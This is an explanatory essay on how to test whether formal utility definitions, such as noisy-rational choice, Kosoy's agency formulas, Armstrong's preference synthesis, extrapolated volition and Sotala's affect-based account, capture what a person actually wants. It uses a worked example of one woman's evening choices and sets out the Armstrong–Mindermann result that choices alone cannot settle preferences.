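# Testing whether a formal definition of a person's utility function captures what the person wants

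## What a utility definition is and what it means for one to be right

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, so that outcomes and gambles over outcomes get higher numbers the more a person wants them. Economists use such functions to describe consumers, decision theorists use them to work out what a rational choice would be, and AI researchers fit them to people's judgements in order to train systems. Nobody observes a utility function directly, so investigators derive one from facts about the person, such as choices, answers to questions, and perhaps brain states. A utility definition is a rule for getting from those facts to a function. Some definitions need only a list of choices, while others, from the mathematical theory of agents, need a full description of the person as a computing system. An investigator who has a definition still has to find out whether the function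 it returns describes what the person wants.

### What the numbers mean

The least demanding kind of utility function, an ordinal one, records only the order of a person's preferences, so any numbers will do as long as preferred outcomes get larger ones. Order alone is not enough to compare gambles by their average utility, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows. Take two fifty-fifty gambles, one between outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, the other between outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if only the order counts, the best outcome can just as well have utility 10 as 5. The averages are then 3 and 5, and the second gamble looks better.

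Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, got round this by using gambles to measure the distances. Someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer this person either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until they do not mind which they get. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 3/4. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, it gets 4. Each new number is four times the old one plus one, and both sets describe the same preferences. Such a utility function is unique "up to positive linear transformation", which means that we can choose the zero point and the unit freely, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the ratios between the gaps are fixed.

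So a utility of zero has no special meaning, and it makes no sense to call one outcome "twice as wanted" as another. Two people's utilities can't be compared either. Two travellers may both put Bangkok at 3/4, though Cardiff is a place one has always dreamed of visiting and only the least bad option for the other. The LessWrong entry *utility function* describes utility as an abstract measure of how strongly an agent pursues one thing relative to the other things it pursues, so utility isn't itself something people seek. A definition can therefore be wrong about the order of the outcomes or the relative size of the gaps between them, but not about its zero or its unit.

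### Ana's evenings

The running example is an invented person, Ana, who spends each evening on her phone, with friends, or working. On 100 evenings she chooses in the moment, and picks the phone 50 times, friends 30 and work 20. When she chooses a day ahead, also for 100 evenings, she picks the phone 10 times, friends 60 and work 30.

To get from these counts to utilities an investigator needs a choice model, an assumed link between a person's utility function and their behaviour, errors included. If Ana always took the option with the highest utility she would do the same thing every evening. The usual remedy is noisy-rational choice, which also goes by the names Boltzmann and logit. It makes the chance of an option rise exponentially with its utility:

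P(x) = exp(u(x)/σ) / Σ exp(u(y)/σ)

The sum runs over all the options on offer, and σ is the noise parameter. As σ shrinks towards zero Ana always takes the best option; as σ grows she picks at random and her choices carry no information. (Many AI papers write β for 1/σ and call it the rationality parameter.) Dividing the chance of the phone by the chance of work cancels the sum, and taking natural logarithms leaves u(phone) − u(work) = σ × (ln 50 − ln 20). Every gap in utility is therefore a difference of logarithms. With σ = 1, definition A, which uses the choices made in the moment, and definition B, which uses the choices made a day ahead, give these results:

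| | Phone | Friends | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks in the moment | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Utility under A | ln 50 − ln 20 = 0.92 | ln 30 − ln 20 = 0.41 | 0 |
| Picks a day ahead | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Utility under B | 0 | ln 60 − ln 10 = 1.79 | ln 30 − ln 10 = 1.10 |

Setting the zero at the least chosen option in each case is only a convention. Moving B's zero to work gives phone −1.10, friends 0.69 and work 0, but the phone still comes last under B and first under A. No change of zero or unit turns one order into the other. Which is Ana's utility function, A or B?

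The unit in which these utilities are measured is a convention. If the investigator had set σ at 2, all the utilities would have doubled and every predicted choice would have stayed the same, because choice frequencies determine only the ratio of utility to noise. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) fixes the noise parameter in advance, at 1 in several examples, while *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) makes the weights that go into the utility add up to one and infers the noise from the data. So B's wider gaps (1.79 against 0.92) do not show that Ana wants her friends more intensely when she plans. She may just be more consistent when she plans.

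*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives the exponential form from the requirement that the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their utilities. The odds of phone over friends times the odds of friends over work equal the odds of phone over work, while the corresponding utility differences add. The only increasing function that turns sums into products is an exponential, so the formula follows once there are at least three options. However, Pitis offers this as a standard for how an artificial agent should choose, and notes that the requirement fails when options resemble each other. If Ana gets a tablet that she likes exactly as much as her phone, the share of evenings the formula assigns to screens rises from half to two thirds, though the tablet adds nothing new to her life.

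A more serious gap, for a case like Ana's, is that the model treats every departure from the best option as uniform random noise and leaves no room for systematic bias. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) makes this point about training AI systems on human comparisons. If Ana spends her evenings on the phone because it happens to be in her hand, the formula can only account for that by giving the phone a higher utility.

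### Well defined, well estimated, right

Definition A is a rule that takes how often Ana picks each option in the moment and returns the utilities that would produce those choice frequencies under noisy-rational choice with σ = 1. The numbers 0.92, 0.41 and 0 are estimates of the rule's output, based on 100 evenings. People who ask whether "the utility function" is right may be asking about the rule, the estimates, or Ana.

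The rule is well defined if it returns one function, up to the choice of zero and unit, for every person it claims to cover. Definition A has small gaps. If Ana had never chosen to work, the rule would require the logarithm of zero, which does not exist. The phrase "in the moment" is also vague, since it could include or exclude a choice made at five o'clock about what to do at seven. Whoever wrote the definition can fix such gaps without learning anything more about Ana.

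The estimate can differ from the rule's output because of sampling error. If the evenings are independent, the standard error of the logarithm of a ratio between two counts is about √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). For friends against work under A, that is √(1/30 + 1/20) = 0.29, on a gap of 0.41, so a hundred evenings do not establish that A's rule ranks friends above work for Ana. The gap between friends and phone under B is 1.79 with a standard error of 0.34, which is large enough to establish the ranking. Ten thousand evenings would cut the standard errors to a tenth.

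They would not reconcile A with B. With perfect data and no gaps in either rule, the phone would still come first under one and last under the other, and the investigator would still not know which order Ana wants her evenings to follow. The investigator cannot answer that question with mathematics or a larger sample, because it concerns whether a rule's output matches its target, the thing the rule is supposed to capture.

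### What "wants" might mean

In ordinary speech, "what Ana wants" can mean several things. On the simplest reading, she wants whatever she chooses. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states, and the phrase "revealed preference" comes from that tradition. On this reading A and B are both correct, each about its own kind of choice, and there is little left to test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* explains why most philosophers resist it. Choices are actions and preferences are states of mind, and people have preferences between things they can never choose, such as which lottery ticket wins. Choices also depend on circumstances. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a dinner guest named Erna leaves the last apple in the fruit basket out of politeness but takes the apple when there is an orange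 beside it, so no fixed ranking of "apple" against "nothing" fits both choices.

Another possible definition is that Ana wants what she says she wants. People can say what they want even among outcomes they never get to choose between, but concern for privacy or status can affect what they say, and they can be mistaken about themselves. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), users ranked urgency as the most important influence on when they wanted an AI system's help with writing, but urgency had almost no correlation with their choices. The effort a task required, which they ranked lower, had the strongest correlation (0.597). This is evidence that people misjudge what drives their choices. It does not quite show that they misreport what they want, since someone may know which evening they would like and be wrong about why they keep ending up with another.

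A utility definition may instead aim to capture enjoyment. Economists before the twentieth century mostly took utility to be pleasure, until Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that rankings would have to do. People sometimes choose what they don't enjoy and pass up what they would enjoy. Ana, for example, may stay at her desk out of duty and take no pleasure in it. Amartya Sen had this kind of case in mind when he argued that people choose from commitment as well as from concern for their own welfare.

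Many philosophers prefer a definition based on what Ana would choose if she were better informed. Richard Arneson's version uses the preferences she would have after thorough deliberation, with all the relevant information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. This excludes choices she makes because she is misinformed. But according to the encyclopedia, there seems to be no easy way to work out what anyone's ideally considered preferences would be.

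Endorsement on reflection is close to this but relies on the judgment of the actual person. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines it as the degree to which a person still supports a course of events when judging it by the preferences they hold at a chosen later time. The result depends on the time chosen, since Ana may judge the same winter of evenings differently at midnight, on Sunday and at seventy. *Compass* (2026), which is about social media feeds and so close to Ana's case, separates "reflective preferences" from stated ones because people cannot produce reflective preferences on demand. These preferences emerge as someone continues to consider their goals and how they want a feed to use their time.

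The literature does not settle which of these is the proper target, and some of its standard wording leaves the matter open. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the utility of an outcome measures how far it is "preferred, or preferable" to the alternatives. These can differ, since Ana's phone may be preferred without being preferable. On some matters, there may also be nothing for a definition to capture. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people who face an unfamiliar question often form a judgement on the spot, which is real at the time but may not last when the context changes.

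### Construct validity

Psychologists had faced this problem with tests of anxiety and intelligence. Some tests are easy to check against a definite outcome. An employer who sets applicants a task with wooden blocks, for example, can see whether the scores predict good work later. Anxiety has no such outcome. A psychiatrist's rating is also a fallible sample of the patient's behaviour, and any better measure used to check the rating would need checking in turn. For such cases, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed that the investigator write down a network of laws connecting the unobservable quality (the construct) to things people can observe, as explicit as current knowledge allows, and then test the laws. Construct validity is the degree to which the measure captures the construct, and the evidence for it is how well the network holds up.

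Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an imaginary test X whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. This correlation can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation of what X measures. It doesn't establish that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might measure academic ambition instead. Cronbach and Meehl therefore add that X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is, at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class, vocational aim or values. Psychologists now call the positive results convergent evidence and the near-zero ones discriminant evidence. The discriminant evidence is much of the reason to doubt that X measures ambition, since a test of ambition should correlate somewhat with vocational aim.

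Cronbach and Meehl concede that when two supposed measures of one construct disagree, the correlation does not show whether the fault lies in one measure, the other, or the idea of the construct. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), which restates their account for economists, adds that where the theory is weak, a failed check may count against the theory and not the measure. This matters for utility because theories of wanting are not strong. The thermometer offers some encouragement. People first trusted mercury because it roughly agreed with what felt hot to the touch. Then observers found that they agreed on its readings and that samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and today nobody corrects a thermometer by touch. A utility definition could in principle gain the same standing, starting in rough agreement with Ana's choices or words and eventually being trusted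 over them when they conflict. But it is far from clear that anything about wanting is as regular as a melting point.

The correlations in the anxiety case are measured across many students, but Ana is one person. Someone testing A or B has to look across many outcomes and occasions in her life, or apply the same rule to many people and see whether it does well in general. A rule that does well in general could still be wrong about Ana.

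The last requirement is agreement on what the word means. Cronbach and Meehl imagine two psychologists, one of whom uses "aggressiveness" for open assault while the other includes repressed hostility. The evidence that convinces one of them that a test measures aggressiveness convinces the other that it does not. The same thing happens if somebody offers Ana a free box that will lock her phone away until morning, and she accepts it. To a tester whose target is reflective endorsement, that is evidence for B. A tester whose target is what she picks in the moment can reply that accepting the box is one more plan made a day ahead, and that the box takes away the thing she wants. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asks the designers of AI benchmarks to justify their choice of construct, population, observable and metric. For Ana, the population is one woman on ordinary evenings,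 the observable is one of two sets of 100 picks, and the metric is a difference of logarithms. The two testers have not agreed on the construct, and until they do, her accepting the box cannot count for or against either definition.

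## Write down the candidate definitions and what each assumes

An investigator has to write a definition down before testing it, in enough detail that nobody can reinterpret it once the results are in. The written version should state the facts the definition takes as input, the rule it applies to them, the utility function it produces, its normative assumption, and an observation that would count against it. A normative assumption is a judgement about which behaviour shows a preference and which is a mistake. Observing the person cannot supply this judgement, because an evening spent on the phone looks the same whether the person preferred to spend it that way or did so by mistake.

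Definition A's normative assumption is that Ana's choices in the moment show what she wants, apart from random noise. If she took the phone far more often on evenings when it was beside her on the sofa, that would count against A, unless its defender accepts that what Ana wants changes with where the phone is.

AI researchers have proposed broader definitions, meant to cover everything a person wants. These require far more than 100 picks.

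### Kosoy's formula

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, designed a protocol in which an AI finds its user, infers the user's utility function and then pursues it. She first called it PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), then Physicalist Superimitation, and now Computational Superimitation. It includes a formula for the probability that an agent has a given utility function U:

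P(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[U(⌈G⌉, π) ≥ U(⌈G⌉, G\*)], with π drawn at random from ξ

G is the program behind the agent's behaviour, and G\* is its policy, meaning its response to every possible input. ⌈G⌉ is the boundary between the agent and the rest of the world, where inputs arrive and actions leave. U scores how well things go when a given policy sits inside that boundary. The policy π is drawn at random from a distribution ξ, so the denominator is the probability that a random policy scores at least as high on U as the agent's. K(U) is the description complexity of U, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing each result by the total over all candidates gives a probability.

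A utility function is more probable if fewer random policies would serve it as well as the agent does, and each extra bit needed to describe it halves its probability. Taking the base-2 logarithm gives a score, −log₂ Pr[…] − K(U), where Pr[…] is the probability that a random policy serves U at least as well as the agent does, and K(U) is the number of bits needed to describe U. Each additional point doubles the probability. The agent's highest score across utility functions also measures how much of an agent it is.

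Without the penalty for length, the definition would always select a function that rewards exactly what the agent does. Even a table would have a utility function, one that rewards being exactly that table. But a function that describes the table in full is very long, so the penalty cancels what it gains in fit.

For example, suppose a basket holds eight fruits and vegetables, four of them red, and somebody refills it after each pick. A shopper picks four times and takes a tomato, an apple, a strawberry and a pomegranate, all red. Suppose also that "pick red things" takes 3 bits to write down.

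| | "Pick red things" | The exact list of picks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that random picks do as well | (1/2)⁴ = 1/16 | (1/8)⁴ = 1/4096 |
| Fit, in bits | 4 | 12 |
| Length, in bits | 3 | at least 12 |
| Score | 1 | at most 0 |

The list needs at least 12 bits because it singles out one sequence among 4,096 and has no pattern that would shorten it. The formula therefore makes "pick red things" at least twice as probable as the list. If the shopper had taken an apple every time, "pick apples" would have won easily, because it is short and would have fit every pick. The 3 bits are an assumption, and a one-bit lead is narrow and changes as the picks accumulate.

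The same arithmetic shows what the formula counts as a want in Ana's case. Each candidate function is scored by how many of her 200 evenings match it, and the random policy chooses each option with equal probability. "Evenings with friends" matches 90, a score that random choices reach about once in 2,500 attempts, so its fit is worth about 11 bits. "Evenings on the phone" matches 60, fewer than the 67 expected by chance, so its fit is worth almost nothing. But "the phone when choosing in the moment, friends when choosing a day ahead" matches 110, which is worth about 32 bits. Unless the extra clause adds more than about 20 bits of complexity, this last function scores highest under the formula. The conflict between A and B then disappears, because this function has Ana wanting different things in different circumstances. A tester whose target is reflective endorsement would say that the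 formula wrongly treats her habit as something she wants.

The normative assumption is that wants are simpler to describe than mistakes, so a penalty on description length removes the mistakes. This is plausible for a slip of the hand, but much less so for a mistake like "take whatever is nearest", which is a very short rule. A tester could check the assumption with an agent whose goal is already known and who makes one systematic error that is short to describe. If the top-scoring function rewards the error, the assumption has failed.

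Kosoy replies to people who doubt that humans have utility functions by noting that people recognise irrational behaviour as irrational and act differently once they learn about it, which suggests that it was never part of their preferences. She also compares a person's utility function to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers use without trouble although nobody can define it exactly. Her first point is a good reason not to infer preferences directly from behaviour. The formula can account for this point only through what people do after they learn of a mistake, since G\* covers their responses to every input, including information about their mistakes.

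Nobody can observe G\* in full, so the protocol relies on a theory of which programs the world contains. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel) describes agents that reason about which computations the physical universe is running. Roughly, the universe is running a program if the world would look different had the program given a different output. The AI looks for "precursors", agents that could have prevented the AI from existing. These include the person who switched it on and possibly that person's cat, which could have chewed through the power cable. The AI narrows the list, for example by requiring that the user's actions affect it quickly. Many programs would produce the same observed behaviour, so the AI picks the one with the highest score. It also evaluates the user as they were before it existed, so it gains nothing by changing them.

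Selecting programs by simplicity may yield a description of physics that reveals nothing about the person. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) points out that if a deterministic universe has a short description, the best specification of a person's behaviour may be essentially that description.

The theory of physicalism also limits which functions the protocol can handle. Roughly, its "monotonicity principle" prevents an agent from ranking any future below the destruction of everything. Many people would rather nothing existed than have everyone suffer forever, and one sincere preference of this kind would count against the definition. Kosoy and Appel reply that something must already have gone terribly wrong for anyone to face such a choice, so the error might do little harm in practice. This supports using the protocol to build AI, but it does not make the function correct.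 Kosoy later called this conflict the strongest objection to the framework, and has since reported a solution that seems satisfactory to her.

### ADAM, and the version with a known prior

Kosoy's later work replaces the random policies with a comparison of program lengths. Her Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM, gives any policy π a number for how much of an agent it is:

g(π) = sup over U and M of [ min{ K(π′) : E(U | ζ_M, π′) ≥ E(U | ζ_M, π) } − K(U, M) ]

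Here π is a policy, a rule that turns the history of observations and actions into the next action. U is any computable function that gives each infinite history a value between 0 and 1. M is a universal Turing machine, in effect a programming language. ζ_M is its Solomonoff prior, a set of starting beliefs that gives more weight to worlds with shorter programs in that language. E(U | ζ_M, π) is the average utility of following π under those beliefs. The minimum is taken over all policies π′ whose expected utility is at least as high as that of π, and it selects the one with the shortest program. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest joint description of the goal and the language, measured in a fixed reference language M₀. "Sup" means the highest value that any choice of U and M reaches or approaches.

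A policy counts as a strong agent if some goal and some set of beliefs are short to describe, yet no short program serves that goal equally well. The definition includes beliefs because behaviour depends on them as well as on goals. A man who carries an umbrella every day may hate getting wet more than other people do, or he may expect more rain.

The version g₀ takes the beliefs as known, with ζ as the prior that goes with M₀:

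g₀(π) = sup over U of [ min{ K(π′) : E(U | ζ, π′) ≥ E(U | ζ, π) } − K(U) ]

Kosoy's utility definition selects the functions U for which this difference is at or near its maximum. For the function that rewards exactly what π does, the difference is about zero or less. Describing that function takes about as many bits as describing π, and the minimum is never larger than K(π), because π itself is one of the policies that do at least as well as π. This holds for any policy. The list of picks in the basket example could likewise score no higher than zero, because every bit of fit it gained added a bit to its description.

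A worse problem is that a good optimiser can be a short program. A program that searches for the plan that scores best on U needs only a description of U, a search procedure and an instruction for how long to search. If such a program serves U as well as π does, the minimum cannot exceed K(U) by much, and the measure stays small however capable π is. Kosoy accepts this point, treats the present version as a toy model, and expects a realistic one to penalise computing time as well as length.

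Both versions share the earlier formula's normative assumption that the shortest adequate goal is the real one. For g₀, the investigator also has to supply the person's beliefs, and an error in those beliefs will cause an error in the inferred goal. In the umbrella case, if the prior gives rain a low probability, the definition implies that the man hates getting wet.

A direct test is to change the language used to measure program length while keeping ζ fixed. Kosoy expects the inferred function to vary wildly for a rock and to be stable for a policy with a very high g₀. But a person's g₀ is finite, and she acknowledges that the inference is probably exact only as g₀ grows without limit, when the agent already chooses optimally and needs no help. She also conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour would determine its utility function, up to a change of zero and unit that could differ between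 regions of outcomes. As stated this is false, because changing the function after an action the agent never takes can leave its behaviour the same. If two languages produced different rankings of Ana's evenings, g₀ would not be well defined for her, and asking whether it was right would be pointless.

### Armstrong's synthesis of partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, starts with what goes on inside the person's head, because he and Sören Mindermann had argued that behaviour cannot establish preferences even if we favour simple explanations (Kosoy disagrees). He builds his definition from partial preferences. A partial preference is a comparison, within a person's mental model, of two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor, or avoiding an alley rather than being mugged in it. Each is weighted by how strongly the person feels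 it.

Most people have only a few such comparisons in mind at any moment, so the investigator has to ask for the rest. Armstrong proposes using "one-step hypotheticals", short questions that a person can answer from a single mental model without a chain of reasoning, because longer questioning can create new preferences. The investigator also has to work out what the person's ideas refer to in the world. Machine learning then groups similar partial preferences and extends each group to cover all situations, and the investigator puts the groups on a common scale and takes their weighted sum.

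The procedure then applies the person's preferences about their own preferences. Wanting to be more generous, for example, raises the weight of some ordinary preferences and lowers the weight of others. Some people also have preferences about the procedure itself, which change how it adds preferences up. A philosopher might want principles to count for more than impulses. The result is a single function, U_H, for one person at about one time. It scores both histories of the world and states of the person, so it can include wishes like being an honourable friend.

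Suppose, with invented weights, that Ana's preference for company gives friends 3 points, her preference for an easy evening gives the phone 4, and her preference for having finished things gives work 2. The order is phone, friends, work, as in definition A. But Ana also wishes she spent less time scrolling. If that wish cuts the weight of ease from 4 to 1, the order becomes friends, work, phone, as in B. If it cuts the weight only to 3.5, the phone stays first. Armstrong says that a vague higher-order wish need not overrule a strong ordinary one, so the order depends on how the investigator measures the strength of her wish and how far it can change the other weights.

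Armstrong acknowledges that treating these features of mental models as preferences is a normative assumption, which "the universe does not compel us" to make. The rule also needs a way to recognise mistakes. If someone wants to go out with a particular person because they falsely believe it will bring happiness and respect, Armstrong's synthesis counts the wish to be happy and respected and drops the wish for the date. Many people would accept that, though some would say they did want that particular person.

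An investigator can test whether the wording and order of questions affect the result. If two sets of equally short questions, asked on the same day but worded or ordered differently, led to functions that ranked Ana's evenings differently, the answers would depend on the questioning as much as on her. Armstrong also wants the designers to check U_H for disastrous results. He acknowledges that if U_H is by definition a synthesis of the person's true preferences, it is hard to say in what sense it could be a disaster. He answers that some of people's concerns about the whole procedure do not fit the format of partial preferences, so designers can leave them out of the synthesis and use them as a check.

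The step that extends partial preferences to all situations is the least developed. A reader of the proposal pointed out that he valued positive conscious experience but could not tell which physical systems have it, and he did not see how machine learning could find out. Armstrong agreed that current methods could not do this, and moved the problem to the stage that connects ideas to the world. The definition does not produce a full utility function until someone solves the problem there.

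### What a person would want after reflection

Other definitions are based on what the person would want under better conditions. An older version of LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives a simple example. Someone who wants a diamond chooses box A, but the diamond is in box B. Their decision is A and their "volition" is B, and a helper who knows where the diamond is should hand over box B.

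The extrapolation can go much further than correcting one false belief. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* extends a person's present way of deciding in directions such as knowing more, understanding themselves better and having more self-control. It also allows for time to consider more arguments, provided that they are not "hacking my brain". Somebody has to decide which arguments those are, and an argument that permanently changed Ana's mind about friendship could be classed either way. Arbital offers this theory as an account of what "right" means, so using it to define what Ana wants adds a further assumption.

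Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed a version for humanity as a whole, as the objective for a friendly AI. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an AI predicts what an idealised version of each person would want, and the desires that converge determine what it pursues. The definition takes humanity in its present state as input and yields a utility function only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* questions whether they would agree. It contrasts a hunter-gatherer who cares about hunting and becoming chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a large random board in Conway's Game of Life could end up empty. It isn't obvious that more knowledge would lead either of them to care about what the other does. For one person, the corresponding requirement would be that different ways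 of extrapolating her wishes give the same result.

Paul Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) tries to define a utility function, U, precisely enough to count as mathematics. "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a goal through a process that would work it out. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises the two steps: make a mathematical model of one human brain, then specify an environment in which that brain spends centuries reflecting on what is good. U is whatever utility function the brain arrives at. The essay compares this to defining n as the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which takes one line to write but is extremely hard to compute. An AI pursuing U would not have to run the reflection, only to reason about how it would probably end.

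Christiano called this definition of U the first precise goal that is "not terrible", meaning that pursuing it would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. He did not claim that U is exactly what the person wants, and he did not think the definition was an adequate solution to controlling AI. A tester should apply the "not terrible" standard when judging his claim, and a higher one when someone else offers U as the definition of a person's utility function.

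The normative assumption is that reflection under the chosen conditions improves a person's wants, so the person at the start should accept the verdict reached at the end. When Christiano published the idea, some readers doubted that the process would work unless the starting brain was above some level of intelligence. Others worried that an AI might sway the verdict if the simulated person thought about what the AI would do. Christiano later worried that the definition depends on the decisions of hypothetical people very unlike any who exist. After centuries in a simulated room with enormous computers, Ana might be wiser, or she might have become a different person who only shares Ana's memories.

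Nobody can run the test in full. A small version would give the same person, or people as alike as possible, the same arguments in different orders and with different lengths of time to think. If their conclusions kept diverging with longer reflection, that would count against the idea that reflection leads to one answer. If their conclusions converged, that would be mild support, since a few weeks of agreement is weak evidence about what would happen over centuries.

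### Sotala's affect-based account and his desiderata

*Desiderata for a Model of Human Values* (Sotala, 2015) lists eight requirements for a definition of human values. The definition should be useful for building safe AI, fit what psychologists know about people, and make testable predictions. It should explain what values do in the mind and agree with theories in neighbouring fields. It should also handle inner conflict, including desires about desires, as well as values that change and new situations that existing values don't clearly cover.

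He illustrates the last requirement with American landowners, who legally owned everything above their land, without limit, until aircraft appeared. Congress then made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. A definition that records only "ownership extends upwards without limit" cannot explain why landowners lost so little in the compromise, because it omits why they valued ownership.

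Sotala applied the list to a 2015 proposal by Sezener, which infers the reward process behind a person's actions by favoring short programs. He found it too general to test, and it did not account for inner conflict or changing values. Kosoy's formula has much in common with that proposal, and several of the same complaints apply. The formula returns one function for the user at one time and does not show how the person came to care about the parts of that function.

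Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, borrows the distinction between reward and value from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. The value of a situation is the reward an agent can expect to get from there onward. Sotala suggests that human values are concepts that group situations in which a person has received rewards, so that the person comes to value the concept for its own sake. The brain stores this value, at least in part, as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that comes with the concept.

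He points to several results that fit this. Rats usually dislike intense salt but come to like it when they are short of salt, as we would expect if affect tracks what is valuable to the animal at the time. Bad feelings spread to related concepts, so a person afraid of snakes may begin to dread zoos, and then invitations that might lead to a zoo. Reinforcement learning programs similarly spread value backwards from one situation to those that lead to it. These results show that affect behaves like a value function, but not that affect is what a person would call their values.

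To apply the definition, an investigator maps the person's sources of reward, which may include food, pain, emotions and moral intuitions, and then the affect attached to each concept. Mechanisms like those the brain uses produce a ranking of outcomes from this. Sotala expects contradictions and suggests modelling how the person would reason their way out of them. He notes that the result may depend on the order in which the person considers their dilemmas. He treats this as useful flexibility, though it is a serious problem for an idealised definition, because an AI might be able to nudge people towards values that are easier to satisfy, if their present values approve of being nudged.

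The normative assumption concerns wanting and liking, which depend on separate processes in the brain. Some interventions suppress one without affecting the other. Sotala bases the definition on liking because wanting without liking seems to him closer to a compulsion, though he calls this a preliminary conjecture. This choice could determine where the phone ranks for Ana. If she reaches for it most evenings but takes little pleasure in it, a definition based on liking ranks it low, which counting her choices could not do.

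Sotala also describes a game in which small children point at one of two trays, one with five treats and the other with two, and receive the tray they did not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats, although they understand the rule. If a definition infers preference from the result, it implies that they want fewer treats. Under an affect-based definition, they like treats but fail to stop themselves from pointing at the tray with more.

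Sotala evaluated his account against a revised list of eight criteria, with mixed results. The framework accommodates differences between people well, but it does not fully explain why someone acts against a higher-order desire. Less emotional people also tend to give more "utilitarian" answers to moral dilemmas, which Sotala cites as evidence against his account because rival theories predicted it and his would not have. He conceded that the framework was not yet specific enough to make new predictions. Anyone who wants to test it on Ana would first have to decide how to measure the affect she attaches to "an evening with friends", and at what time of day.

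## Find out what choices alone cannot settle

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that more data about choices cannot replace normative assumptions. On their argument, even if an investigator knew what Ana would choose in every possible situation, with the phone beside her or locked away, in the moment or a day ahead, her choices would not determine what she wants.

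Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers rewards from behaviour. A reward function gives each action in each situation a number, and the person's utility is the total of these rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. A choice model, which they call a planner, takes a reward function and returns a policy, meaning how the person behaves in each situation. The investigator sees only the behaviour and has to work out both the choice model and the reward function, like someone who is told that two numbers multiply to 12 and has to say which two.

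### Any wants fit any choices

For any policy and any reward function, a choice model that ignores its input and always returns that policy will turn the function into the policy. This is the whole proof of Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, and they call it trivial. So "Ana wants to work every evening" fits her 50 evenings on the phone perfectly, provided that she picks the phone half the time whatever she wants.

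A helper's regret is the gap between the best result it could have achieved for Ana and the result it did achieve. A theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues implies that, whatever plan the helper follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any plan and any reward function. Ana's choices alone cannot rule out that this reward function is hers, so a helper that relies only on her choices cannot guarantee a smaller regret.

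The usual way out is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by description complexity and then exhibit three pairs that fit any policy and are easy to describe once we have the policy:

| Choice model | Reward function | What the pair implies about Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Always returns her actual policy | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and acts by reflex |
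| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She dislikes exactly what she does |

These pairs are "degenerate" because none of them separates what Ana wants from the mistakes she makes. They are also almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits her. Suppose that simplest pair takes a million bits to write down. One short instruction applies its choice model to its reward function to get her policy, and another turns the policy into a degenerate pair. If the two instructions total 500 bits, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,500 bits, so simplicity gives almost no reason to reject it.

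A fourth pair causes more trouble. It can be built from the true choice model and reward function, whatever they are, by reversing the sign of every reward and having the choice model first reverse the sign of its input. The two reversals cancel, so the new pair yields the same behaviour, and its description is only a few bits longer or shorter. Favouring simpler pairs therefore can't distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

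### What is proved and what is not

Armstrong and Mindermann prove unconditionally that any reward function fits any policy and that the three degenerate pairs always fit. Their results about simplicity, however, depend on the programming language used to measure length. They assume a "reasonable" language, one in which the short instructions really are short. One could invent a language that encodes the true account of Ana as the single digit 0 and makes every rival enormously long, and nobody has a general criterion for excluding such languages. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent built on description complexity, behave disastrously.

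Two pairs of "comparable complexity" can still differ greatly in probability. If each extra bit halves a pair's probability, a pair that is ten bits shorter is about a thousand times more probable. A language in which reversing a sign takes ten extra bits would favour the ordinary Ana over the reversed one by that factor. But that preference would come from how the language writes minus signs, and in most languages "take the highest" and "take the lowest" are equally long.

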